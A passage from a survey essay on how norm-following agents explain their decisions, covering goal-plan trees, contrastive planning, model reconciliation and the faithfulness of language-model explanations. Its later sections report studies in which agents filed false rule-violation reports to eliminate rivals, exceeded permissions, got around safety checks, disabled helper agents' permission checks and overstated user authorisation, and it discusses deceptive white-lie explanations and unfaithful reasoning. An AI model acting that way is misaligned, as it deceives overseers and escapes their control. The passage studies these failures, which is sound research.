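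1. It finds the plan that produced the order. This plan requires the robot to be at the fridge and the fridge to contain no beer.
2. It searches the plan library for plans that include getting a beer. If it finds several, it chooses the one whose conditions are most similar to those of the actual plan.
3. It lists what this second plan requires that the actual plan does not. Here, the fridge must contain beer and the robot must not already be holding one.
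4. For each requirement, it searches backwards for the last event that made it false. The robot was not holding a beer, so that requirement was met. But just before ordering, it had dropped its belief that there was beer in the fridge.

(Davies and Esfandiari list only the beer in the fridge at step 3, but the other requirement makes no difference to the result.)

Winikoff's algorithm would also report that there was no beer. Ex-Plan also gives the time when the robot came to believe this, so a developer can check the sensor reading from that moment.

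Ex-Plan also found the relevant events in two other simulations, one with a cleaning robot that skipped a crowded dining room and one with a car that turned left instead of right. The explanation for the car's turn is less useful. The car's two plans differ only in the direction of the chosen route, so the explanation amounts to "I turned left because I was no longer going to turn right." The real reason was a report of heavy traffic earlier in the log. Ex-Plan can trace such causes if the log contains enough information to connect them.

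### The office questions

Neither question from the office example fits this method easily. The colleague's question, "Why did you miss the meeting?", is about something the agent didn't do. She can rephrase it as "Why did you attend the interview instead of the meeting?", but this doesn't help if the tree contains only the agent's goals. Such a tree includes the interview because it leads to the certificate, but not the meeting, which only a norm requires. The algorithm therefore has nothing to compare the interview with.

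The agent could reply that it wanted the certificate. This is true and partly explains why it went to the interview, but the colleague wouldn't learn that the agent had a duty to attend the meeting, that it broke this duty, or that it ranked another duty higher. An agent without norms in its tree can give its motives but cannot say which rules it broke or what excused it.

The developer's question, "Why did it drop the report?", raises a different problem, because a goal-plan tree shows how an agent pursues a goal but not why it adopted that goal instead of another. A designer could get around this by making the strike and the report two branches of one goal. If both were available, the algorithm's explanation would then be that the agent preferred the strike.

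This answer is false because the plans with the strike and the report were tied, and the agent may have picked one at random. Winikoff's algorithm infers a preference whenever the agent passes over an available branch, so it cannot distinguish a preference from a random choice. A developer who believed the answer would look for a ranking that doesn't exist.

AgentSpeaX avoids this mistake because it requires evidence of a preference. Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge a similar limit in Ex-Plan, which can explain a choice between two usable plans only if the log records how the agent made it. For the office agent, the log would need an entry such as "tie, chosen at random".

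### Adding norms to the tree

In *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues turn each norm into a small goal-plan tree. If the norm requires something, its tree has three branches: break the norm, comply with it, or do nothing because it does not apply. The designer labels the branches with their consequences and links the tree to the point in the agent's plans where the agent can still comply. Several earlier BDI systems let agents break norms or consider them when choosing plans, but this one also lets agents add a step to comply, and it works in existing programming languages.

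One example is an agent that commutes by train and must have a ticket. The ticket costs 1, and the agent counts the possible fine as 1.5 after allowing for the chance that it isn't caught. An agent that likes to support public services multiplies the ticket's cost by 0.5, so it buys a ticket. An agent that doesn't might multiply the cost by 2, which makes the ticket worse than the fine, so it travels without a ticket.

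This design is meant to help agents decide, but it produces a goal-plan tree with valuings, so the explanation algorithm should work on it too. If asked why it had no ticket, the second agent could answer that it preferred risking the fine to paying the fare, which would be a faithful explanation but a poor justification.

In the office example, the meeting duty would become a choice between attending and staying away, and the agent could tell its colleague that it knew about the duty and preferred to break it. It still might not explain why, because each norm has its own tree and the method does not detect that the meeting and the interview were at the same time. The designer would have to add this conflict, for example by letting the agent attend the meeting only if it is free. An agent that decides by argument detects the clash from the timing of its actions.

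Prohibitions can also be difficult. The agent can easily check a ban on *going* to the office, because going there is an action in its plans. To obey a ban on *being* at the office, it would have to predict which plans would take it there, and ordinary BDI platforms cannot do this. Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues suggest banning the action that leads to the forbidden situation, which often works.

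### Ranking obligations against desires

The BOID architecture, which has ordered rules for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, deals with norms earlier, when the agent chooses its goals. *A Classification of Cognitive Agents* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2002) classifies agents by how they resolve conflicts between these rules. A *social* agent puts its obligations before its desires, while a *selfish* agent does the reverse. If both want to strike but are obliged to attend the meeting, the social agent attends and the selfish one goes on strike.

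The office agent does not fit either type. Like a selfish agent, it ranks the report above the office ban. But a selfish agent would also rank the strike above the meeting duty, and the office agent has no preference between them. The office agent also ranks the interview obligation above the meeting obligation, which an order between obligations and desires cannot express. The designer would have to use the numbers that Broersen and colleagues assign to individual rules.

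BOID and goal-plan trees could work together, because BOID produces goals and a tree shows how the agent pursues them. The developer could use the order of the rules to find out why the agent chose the strike over the report, and the tree to find out why it took each step towards the certificate. She would still not learn why the rules were in that order. *BOID* (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2022) presents a later version of the architecture, as part of a project to build agents that make explicit how they choose and prioritise goals.

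## Explaining a plan by comparing it with what the person expected

An agent can report its goals, beliefs and preferences accurately and still not address what puzzled the person who asked. She often had a different plan in mind and wants to know what is wrong with it. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) retells a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and replied, "That's where the money is." His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than something else, but not why he robbed anything at all.

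Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people plans for three tasks and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 began with "why", and 151 fitted one of seven contrastive forms, such as "Why is action A used, rather than action B?" The questions are good evidence that people ask about particular choices, but weaker evidence that they have an alternative in mind. Nearly half of the 151 asked why the plan included an action "rather than not", a form that fits any question like "Why did you do that?"

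A plan can surprise someone because she has the facts of the task wrong, in which case model reconciliation corrects them. It can also surprise her when she has the facts right but hasn't worked out what follows from them. Contrastive planning then works out the consequences of the plan she expected.

### Contrastive planning

The contrastive answers that Winikoff draws from goal-plan trees give the reasons for a choice, and the arguments of Mahesar and Parsons show that a finished plan works. Contrastive planning instead computes what would have happened if the agent had followed the person's suggestion. The program of Krarup and colleagues does this as follows:

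1. The person chooses a form of question and fills in the details, for example "Why is action A not used in the plan?"
2. The program turns the question into a constraint, in this case that the plan must include A. It invents a fact that only A can make true and adds that fact to the goal.
3. The original planner solves the constrained problem.
4. The program checks that the new plan is also valid for the original problem.
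5. It displays the two plans side by side with their costs, and colours the actions that it added, removed or moved.
6. The person accepts one of the plans or asks another question, which can add a further constraint.

In their example, two warehouse robots called Tom and Jerry have to deliver two pallets. In the original plan, which takes 20.003 minutes, Tom prepares the shelves and Jerry carries both pallets. Tom passes the second pallet early on, so a user asks why Tom doesn't load it. With that action added, the best plan the planner finds takes 23.502 minutes, about three and a half minutes longer. The program does not explain the delay, but the user can find the reason in the new plan. Only one robot can be at a shelf at a time, so Jerry waits for 11 minutes at the next shelf until Tom has collected the pallet and left.

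The planner can also follow a suggestion in a way that misses its point. When a user asks why Tom didn't prepare shelf 4, the planner produces a 23.004-minute plan in which he prepares it but never uses it. Krarup and colleagues also wrote a stricter constraint, requiring the suggested action to contribute to a goal. The resulting plan takes 29.003 minutes, and Tom uses shelf 4 only to put a pallet down and pick it up again. A user who had a sensible purpose for shelf 4 would learn little from either plan. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a method that derives properties that any plan with the person's alternative must have, rather than relying on a single example.

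The extra planning usually takes little time. In tests on standard problems, the planner ran out of time on 86 of 840 constrained versions, and the median delay was under four seconds for every problem. On the harder problems, many of the constrained plans were better than the originals, because the planner had not found the best plan the first time. Then the faithful answer to "Why didn't you do it my way?" is that the planner didn't find that plan.

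Krarup and colleagues also asked 20 people to use the program until they were satisfied that they understood the warehouse plan. Half saw the differences and costs highlighted, and half saw only the two plans. The median response to statements that the explanations were satisfying was "somewhat agree" with highlighting and "neutral" without it. Since both groups received the alternative plan, this difference shows the value of highlighting, not of contrastive planning itself. Some participants also wanted to know the logic behind an action, or to have the explanation in a sentence. *Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* (2025) proposes an algorithm that could help with the second request by narrating only the differences between two plans.

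### Model reconciliation

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, argue that an agent that explains a plan only in terms of its own model delivers a "soliloquy". A model is a set of statements about the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, changes and costs. If the person's model differs from the agent's, the agent's best plan may look wasteful or impossible to her. The agent therefore looks for corrections to her model that would make its plan look best to her. She doesn't have to name an alternative plan; *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) treats her question as "Why this plan instead of any other?"

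*C*(*π*, *M*) is the cost of plan *π* under model *M*, and *C*\*(*M*) is the lowest cost of any plan under *M*. An explanation changes the person's model into a new model *M′*, and every change must agree with the agent's own model. The explanation is *complete* if *C*(*π*, *M′*) = *C*\*(*M′*), so the person can no longer think of a plan that costs less. A *minimally complete explanation* is a complete explanation with the fewest possible changes. To find one, the agent starts from the person's model and tries single corrections, then pairs, and so on until its plan has the lowest cost under the corrected model.

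The example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. To carry a block to another location, it picks up the block, tucks its arm, moves and puts the block down. If each action costs 1, this plan costs 4. What the person makes of it depends on what she believes:

| The person's beliefs about moving | Cheapest plan she can find | The robot's plan looks |
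|---|---|---|
| It needs no preparation. | 3 | one action too long |
| The arm must be tucked. | 4 | best |
| The arm must be tucked and the torso lowered, which takes a separate action. | 5 | impossible |

Telling her that the arm must be tucked moves her from the first row to the second. This single correction is the minimally complete explanation. But if she later learns that the torso must be lowered too, she moves to the third row and the plan stops making sense. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a *minimally monotonic explanation* as the shortest one that no further correction can invalidate. Here it consists of two corrections, that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it.

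Minimal explanations can be much shorter than a full list of differences. In one set of test problems with ten differences between the models, two or three corrections were enough. But finding a minimal explanation can be slow. On four problems, the search took between 2 and 19 seconds when the models had three differences, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours when they had ten.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea with people in a later paper with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In the first study, 22 participants explained routes through a damaged building to a teammate whose map was out of date. The 12 with no length limit mostly listed every difference between the maps, while the 10 asked to be brief mostly gave minimally complete explanations. Some participants also compared the route with specific alternatives, as in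 contrastive planning.

In the second study, 27 participants judged a robot's routes and could ask for corrections to their own maps. Those who asked mostly judged correctly whether the route was the best one. But every route they received a complete explanation for was the best one, so the study does not show whether people would notice if an explanation supported a bad plan.

The robot can also avoid the need to explain by doing what the person expects. In the second study, the robot's own best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Compromise routes had an average cost of 8.5 and needed one correction, while routes that already looked best to the person had an average cost of 16 and needed none. Participants still asked for an explanation of the routes that needed no corrections about a third of the time.

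### Showing which norms the alternative would have broken

Neither method says anything specific about norms. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, in *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions*, compare the agent's conduct with an alternative according to the rules that each would break. Their example is a robot that goes shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch. It can afford only one of them, but it could walk out without paying. It has two rules in temporal logic, where **G** means "always", **F** means "eventually", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and":

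- ⟨*o*⟩. **G** ¬(leave ∧ holding(*o*) ∧ ¬bought(*o*)): never leave the store with an object that you have not bought.
- ⟨*o*⟩. **F** (leave ∧ holding(*o*)): leave the store with every object.

The ⟨*o*⟩ means that the robot counts violations separately for each object, so stealing two things is worse than stealing one. Each rule also has a weight and a priority. The robot adds up the weighted violations of rules with the same priority, but breaking a higher-priority rule once is worse than any number of lower-priority violations. The rule against theft has the higher priority here.

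| What the robot could do | Objects stolen | Objects left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the glasses | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch and steal the glasses | 1 | 0 |
| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 |

The first two options tie for best, and the robot buys the glasses. When someone asks why something happened, it answers in three stages:

1. It checks that the thing did happen. If someone asks why it didn't buy anything, it replies that it bought the glasses.
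2. It checks whether things could have gone otherwise. If someone asks why it didn't buy everything, it replies that this was impossible.
3. If there was an alternative, it constructs one and compares the violations. If someone asks why it didn't leave with everything, it replies that it could have, but that this would have broken more important rules.

The person can then ask how the robot would have done it, which rules it would have broken and why that would have been worse. The robot replies that it would have taken the glasses without buying them, and that doing so is worse than leaving the watch behind. If she asks why it bought the glasses, the robot admits that it could have avoided buying them without breaking more important rules. Winikoff's algorithm would have reported that the robot preferred the glasses, but the robot has no such preference.

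The answers draw on the same rules and priorities as the decision. But the program assumes that the robot acted as well as its rules allow, and doesn't check whether the alternative might have been better, which is what a developer needs to find out when she suspects a fault. The program also works only where the outcome of every action is certain, and it can put only simple rules into English.

Kasenberg and colleagues tested the answers with 89 people, who each read five written dialogues. One version contained the full answers. A second kept the content but stated the rules in stilted, half-translated logic, and a third said only that the alternative would have broken more important rules, without naming any. Participants who read the full answers rated their understanding of what the robot was saying and how it made decisions higher than those who read either of the other versions. They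 also trusted its ability to obey norms more than those who read the stilted version (*p* = .004), but the difference from the vague version was not statistically significant (*p* = .060). Kasenberg and colleagues count their hypothesis about trust as confirmed, which overstates this result. The study measured how well people felt they understood the robot, not whether they could predict what it would do.

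### The office questions

In Shams and colleagues' office example, the agent joins the strike, earns the certificate, drops the report and misses the meeting. Krarup and colleagues' planner has to reach every goal, so before applying it to this example, a designer would have to let it drop goals and break norms, and have it compare plans as the office agent does.

The colleague's question, "Why did you miss the meeting?", then becomes the constraint that the agent must attend. Only plan 1 satisfies this constraint. It breaks no norm but achieves only the report goal, so the comparison shows that the agent would have had to give up both the strike and the certificate to attend. This explanation is true, but it omits the interview duty that the agent cited in the Socratic dialogue. That duty never applies in plan 1 because the agent doesn't take the theory test. The colleague might conclude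 that the agent put its own goals before its duties.

The developer gets a better answer to her question, "Why did it drop the report?" When the planner has to include the report, it finds plan 2, and she learns at once that plan 2 ties with plan 4.

For model reconciliation, the answer depends on what the colleague believes. Suppose she knows everything except that the meeting and the interview are at the same time. She can then imagine a plan in which the agent submits the report, earns the certificate and attends both, without breaking a norm. A single correction, that the two clash, rules out that plan and makes plan 4 as good as any other. The developer, however, may already have the same model as the agent. Plan 4 is one of the best plans in that model, so she would need no correction and would learn nothing about its tie with the other best plans.

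To use Kasenberg and colleagues' method, a designer would write the agent's goals as rules and give every rule a weight and a priority. If the weights and priorities reproduced the agent's choice and made the strike and the report equally important, the agent would tell the developer that it could have submitted the report without breaking more important rules. She would still have to find out whether somebody had decided that the two were equally important or had never thought about it.

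### When the agent has to guess what the person believes

Chakraborti and colleagues assumed in 2017 that the agent has the person's model, written in the same formal language as its own. In practice the agent would have to guess what that model contains. If it wrongly assumes that the colleague knows about the interview, it may correct a mistake she hasn't made and leave her real one uncorrected. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) adds that there can be several minimal explanations, and that people value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory.

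Contrastive planning avoids this problem because the person states the alternative in her question. She only needs to use the same names for actions and objects as the planner. However, the program cannot determine what she has misunderstood, or whether she understands the plan when she stops asking questions.

Recent work uses language models to better guess what a person expects. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) argues that a robot can't realistically be expected to know its user's whole mental model. Instead, the robot gives a language model the user's question and its own data, and the language model predicts where the user's understanding differs from the robot's. The robot can therefore explain a disagreement about where things are, as well as why a plan is best. This method requires much less from the user, but the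 prediction can still be wrong, so it would help for the robot to check it with her.

The agent's model may also be the wrong one. If it shows a clear corridor as blocked, model reconciliation will pass that mistake on to the person. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that neither side is likely to have a complete model and proposes a dialogue in which either can correct the other. This is essential for developers, who often ask for an explanation because they suspect the agent has something wrong.

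### Explanations that satisfy the listener but mislead her

An agent that searches for the shortest statement that will make its plan look best may choose a false one, because a false statement can be shorter than any true one. Chakraborti and colleagues prevent this by requiring every correction to agree with the agent's own model, but they note that without this requirement the agent could deceive people.

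Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people about a searcher who takes a roundabout route through a damaged building because rubble blocks several places. A truthful explanation would have to list them all, but falsely saying that one particular door is blocked would satisfy the searcher's teammate just as well. Participants were fairly receptive to this white lie, especially when a person told it to a robot, which about 60% viewed favourably. Support disappeared when they learned that the teammate would find out, unless the teammate was a robot. Because the case was imaginary, these opinions don't show how a real teammate would react to being deceived.

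An explanation can be true and still mislead by leaving something out. A person who knows only that Fetch must tuck its arm could drive the robot with its torso raised and tip it over. The longer, monotonic explanation would also warn her about the torso. An agent could give the short explanation first and then offer the remaining differences, at least where a gap in the person's knowledge could be dangerous.

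A true and complete explanation can still be unfaithful to the reasoning behind a decision. Chakraborti and Kambhampati also asked about a searcher who says that the two halves of the building are not connected in the upper part of the map. This is accurate, but the searcher may not have thought about the route in those terms. When both teammates were human, only 15% of participants objected, and support was even higher when the searcher was a robot. This may not matter to a teammate who needs to find her way around. But a developer who took the explanation as an account of the robot's reasoning would look for a step that compares the two halves of the building, which might not exist.

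## Deciding by numbers, learning or language model and explaining afterwards

An explanation is most likely to differ from the reasoning behind a decision when a separate step produces it after the agent has decided. Many designers accept this risk because they see no other way to build an agent that does its job well. The methods covered so far mostly need somebody to write down the agent's goals, actions and norms in a form that a program can reason about, and for many jobs nobody can. For example, no designer could list the rules for finding a security flaw that nobody has noticed yet, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions a product that uses the model to scan a company's code for flaws and suggest repairs.

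Deciding by numbers also lets an agent handle uncertainty. It can multiply the value of each outcome by its probability to decide whether a doubtful certificate is worth missing a meeting for.

Explaining afterwards has practical advantages too. Developers can improve the explainer without changing the agent, and they can explain agents that others built, as Vineis and colleagues do from execution traces. On this view, Langley's demand that agents decide transparently wrongly puts transparency ahead of performance. If a car that learned to drive had half as many accidents as one with readable rules, most passengers would choose the first car and accept a rougher explanation of its decisions.

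### A utility with named terms

A designer can answer Shams and colleagues' objection to numerical utilities by labelling each part of the total utility, as in Merhout and Inclezan's nurse-scheduling agent. Suppose the office agent values the report and the strike at 20 points each and the certificate at 30. It has a 70% chance of passing the theory test, so the certificate is worth 21 points on average. The agent loses 12 points for missing the meeting and 5 for breaking the office ban.

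| Plan | Report | Strike | Certificate | Meeting duty | Office ban | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 21 | −12 | 0 | 29 |
| 3 | 20 | 0 | 21 | −12 | −5 | 24 |
| 4 | 0 | 20 | 21 | −12 | 0 | 29 |

The agent carries out plan 4. When the colleague asks why it missed the meeting, a program subtracts the points for plan 1, the only plan that includes the meeting, from those for plan 4. The strike and the report cancel out, which leaves 21 points for the certificate against 12 for the duty. The agent can reply, "I would have had to give up a 70% chance of the certificate, and I put that above the meeting." It can add that it would have attended if its chance of passing had been below 40%, because the certificate would then have been worth less than 12 points.

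The developer, who wants to know why the agent dropped the report, subtracts plan 2's value from plan 4's and gets zero. She learns that the two plans tied and that somebody gave the strike and the report the same value.

These answers are faithful because they use the figures that produced the decision, but they make the agent look worse than it did when it decided by argument. In that case it could justify missing the meeting by citing its duty to attend the interview. That duty isn't in the table because no plan breaks it, so the agent can only report that it gave up a duty for one of its goals.

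A weakness of adding up penalties is that the agent would break any norm to get the certificate if the certificate were valuable enough. A designer can prevent this by giving some norms absolute priority, as Kasenberg and colleagues do with the shopping robot's rule against theft.

Splitting a total into named terms also works only if the terms add up. Suppose missing the meeting loses the agent 12 points, but 30 if it also fails to submit the report, because then nobody accounts for the funding. The extra 18 points come from the two failures together. The designer would have to name that combination as a separate term, and an agent with many such combinations would need a long table.

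### Learned decisions

An agent that learns by trial and error usually estimates a single number for each action, the total reward it can expect afterwards. Reward decomposition, which Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, list among earlier ways to explain such agents, replaces that number with a sum:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*₁(*s*, *a*) + *Q*₂(*s*, *a*) + … + *Q*ₙ(*s*, *a*)

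Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action *a* in situation *s*, and each *Q* on the right covers one kind of reward, such as delivered passengers or broken norms. The agent still picks the action with the highest total, but a developer can see which kind of reward put that action ahead.

Alcaraz's taxi is close to this design because it learns expected points and expected norm violations separately. These two numbers could show that waiting until evening for a late customer was expected to earn more points without extra violations. They wouldn't show that waiting was attractive because of the exception for late customers, since they measure only what the taxi expects and not why it expects it.

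A designer might ask a language model to turn such figures into sentences. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) studies when this fails, and warns that an explanation can score well on every quality measure and still be wrong about the agent. A fixed template produces duller sentences, but it cannot add a reason that isn't in the figures.

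Boggess and colleagues explain learned behaviour without looking inside the agent at all. They study teams of robots in which each robot has its own *policy*, a learned rule that turns what it observes into what it does. The robots see only their immediate surroundings and share no clock. An operator in a search-and-rescue mission might ask, "When do robots 2 and 4 do task C?" The program answers as follows:

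1. It runs the policies many times in simulation. For each run it draws a diagram of the completed tasks, with arrows from earlier tasks to later ones. Two tasks that different robots completed may have no known order.
2. It finds the points in these diagrams where robots 2 and 4 complete task C, and notes which other tasks came first or might have come first.
3. It uses a standard algorithm to find the shortest combination of conditions that separates these points from all the others.
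4. It puts the result into a sentence, with "must" for conditions that certainly came first and "may" for the rest: task A must be complete, and task B may need to be.

The program answers "Why not?" questions the same way, except that it looks for the conditions missing from the situation the operator describes. For "What happens next?", it lists the tasks that followed and those that may have followed.

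Boggess and colleagues tested these answers with 21 people, who used them to predict what the robots would do. Participants got significantly more questions right than with explanations adapted from a single-agent method. The difference was more than two standard deviations for all three types of question. In a separate study of 20 people, summaries based on the diagrams raised the average score from 3.1 to 4.25 out of 6. The explanations used for comparison omitted every uncertain condition, so their poor quality may account for some of the gap. The participants also answered questions about a team of robots without working in one.

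The method gives the operator reliable patterns, which may be enough for planning her next move. But a task that always came before task C in simulation may not have influenced the robots. For the office agent, the method might report that the agent attends the meeting only when it hasn't taken the theory test. The colleague could use this to predict the next absence, but she wouldn't know that the agent had broken a duty. The answers also become vague when robots act very independently. In a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, all 153 conditions in the answers to "when" questions were uncertain.

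### Language-model agents under norms

A language-model agent usually receives its norms as sentences in its instructions, and it can also state its reasons in sentences. This makes it easy for teammates and developers to ask it questions, but a norm in the instructions may have little influence on the decision.

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) placed such agents in three simulated settings. In one, the agents marketed products on social media under rules against deceptive claims. Some of the agents had extra training on bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to marketing. They received the same rules as the others but broke them much more often. In the marketing setting, they also filed more false reports of violations, which got rivals removed. Some wrote openly in their reasoning about using reports to eliminate competitors. Ye and Steinhardt think the agents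 did this deliberately more often than these passages show, because an agent need not write down its reasons.

Newer models keep to their instructions better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Anthropic similarly found Mythos 5.1 less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints. But in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, Mythos 5.1 got around safety checks or launched helper agents with their permission checks disabled. It sometimes got around the checks by overstating what the user had authorised, giving a false justification in order to break the norm.

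Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *PAVE*, give language-model agents an explicit procedure for deciding when to break a rule. Each agent is a character in a simulated town, with a personality and a list of rules such as "stop at red lights". Before it acts, a language model scores the situation from 1 to 100 on five questions:

- **Risk:** how likely is a penalty, given how far away the nearest officer is?
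- **Others' conduct:** what share of the people nearby are obeying the rule?
- **Expected norm:** how strongly does the character believe that others think one ought to obey?
- **Benefit:** how much would the character gain by breaking the rule?
- **Legitimacy:** does the situation justify breaking it?

The model adds a one-sentence reason to the scores for risk, expected norm and benefit. For legitimacy, it writes three sentences on whether obeying would cause real harm, whether the violation is the smallest that would work, and whether there is a lawful alternative. A further step decides whether to obey and writes two or three sentences of justification, which must mention at least two of the scores. If legitimacy is below the character's personal threshold, the agent must obey, however large the benefit.

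In the main example, a careful scientist called Carlos has a threshold of 65. When a fire breaks out two squares away, the legal direction along a one-way street would take him back through the burning kitchen. The model scores the legitimacy of breaking the rule at 91, so Carlos goes the wrong way. Once he is 15 squares from the fire, the score falls to 42 and he obeys the rules again. An example in the model's instructions gives being late for a meeting a score of 12.

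With GPT-4o as the language model, agents near the fire broke the relevant rules at 81% of their decision points, and broke unrelated ones only 2% of the time. Late commuters who saw others jaywalk copied them 4% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary language-model agents and 39% when the gate was removed. The increase without the gate is good evidence that the legitimacy score affects what the agents do.

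The scores also helped to explain why ordinary agents mostly queued at the red light while the café burned. Yehia and colleagues traced this fault to a score for the importance of events. The fire averaged only 29 out of 100 because the scoring instructions gave high scores to socially rare events, such as a break-up, rather than to dangerous ones.

The one-sentence reasons are less trustworthy than the scores. The required format puts each score before its reason, and a language model generates text in order, so each score is fixed before its reason is written. The decision step then receives the scores without the reasons, so the reasons cannot have influenced the decision, though they may still describe it correctly. A designer could improve this by asking for the reasons first. Thirty human evaluators rated the quality of the final justifications 5.69 out of 7 on average, which shows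 that they were plausible but not that they were faithful.

PAVE would also handle the office example poorly. It evaluates one rule at a time, and the instructions reserve high legitimacy scores for threats to safety and other genuine emergencies. It would therefore direct the agent to obey both the meeting duty and the interview duty, although the agent cannot do both.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

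A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers (a *chain of thought*) or explain its answer on request. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives three reasons to doubt explanations given on request. The model generates them like any other text, without access to the process behind its answer. Asking for an explanation can change the answer. Models also tend to make things up or tell users what they want to hear.

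Early experiments also supported these doubts about chains of thought. Researchers added a hint to a question and found that models often changed their answer to match the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), which reviews this work, adds that written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem, but that models often keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

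The hint test is becoming less useful because newer models are harder to mislead. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measure whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. In one of their tasks, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether he has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, sees this answer and a similar patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. It predicts the first model's answer for the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

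(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the explanation has closed a third of the gap.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Every model's explanations helped on average, closing between 11% and 37% of the gap. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so even a perfect predictor couldn't have closed the whole gap, but it could have closed 78% for one of the two models they checked and 91% for the other. This is the strongest evidence so far that a model's explanations contain information about how it decides.

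But most of that information did not depend on the model's self-knowledge. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the predictors still got roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. A model's own explanation added only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Much of the information in an explanation is therefore what a sensible outsider would have guessed. That may be enough for a teammate, but a developer is often looking for a cause that nobody would guess.

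Between 6% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. Explanations helped least on moral dilemmas, the closest of the seven datasets to a norm conflict, where they closed only 6% of the gap. In one dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 let it continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, which again killed the men. The principle could justify the first decision, but it can't have been the whole reason for it.

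The misleading explanations apparently came from the models' difficulty in describing how they used complicated information, not from an attempt to hide prejudice. When the task was to predict a person's income, changing the person's education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, but changing their sex, race or age did not.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that such explanations also made human participants more accurate and more confident in predicting a model's answers, although the size of the effect depended on how the researchers chose the new cases.

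Prediction is still an indirect test, because an explanation can help someone predict an agent's decisions without naming what caused them. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested explanations more directly by training models to choose for reasons the researchers already knew. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chose between options such as flats or refrigerators by adding up five features with random weights. One character might care a lot about ceiling height and dislike natural light. They trained GPT-4o on 50 choices by each character without showing it the weights. Then they estimated the weights behind the model's new choices and, in separate conversations, asked the model what weights it used.

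The reported weights correlated with the real ones at *r* = .54, where 1 would be a perfect match. An untrained copy of the model reached only .10, so common sense cannot account for the result. Further training on correct reports about other characters raised the correlation to .74. It also raised the correlation from .46 to .71 for preferences that the researchers had not planted. The best result that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people describing their own choices is about .80.

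This is encouraging for anyone who wants a language-model agent to report a utility with named terms. But a correlation of .54 accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the weights, and even .74 for only about 55%. The agent in the office might correctly report that it cared about the certificate and still be badly wrong about how much. Plunkett and colleagues also don't claim that the models introspected. Training may have taught them both to choose in a certain way and to describe their choices that way.

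Models do worse when asked what would have changed their decision, as when a colleague asks, "What would have made you attend?" *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models' answers were either trivial, because they changed far more than necessary, or misleading. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models do better, but that one way of prompting made the answers look more convincing but made them less faithful.

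All these studies concern single answers. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) examined agents that played poker and had to state each decision before acting on it. Claude Haiku 4.5 departed from its stated decision only 0.7% of the time, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-Reasoner 1.4%. A cruder program that guessed each decision from the wording of the agent's reasoning gave a figure of 26% for Haiku, mostly because it mistook options the agent had only mentioned for the one it had chosen. Some reports of unfaithful agents may contain similar errors.

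The weakness was that the agent's stated decision did not always follow from its reasoning. In one hand, Haiku estimated its chance of winning at 42% and the break-even chance at 16.7%. It correctly restated its rule, to raise if the first figure exceeded the second by more than five percentage points, but then decided only to call because its hand was of "marginal strength". A third of the mistakes that Wang could classify were of this kind, and in 99.5% of those the agent was more cautious than its rule. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut such mistakes from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. They made up only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's mistakes.

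An agent under norms could fail in the same way, by quoting a norm accurately and then deciding on some other ground.

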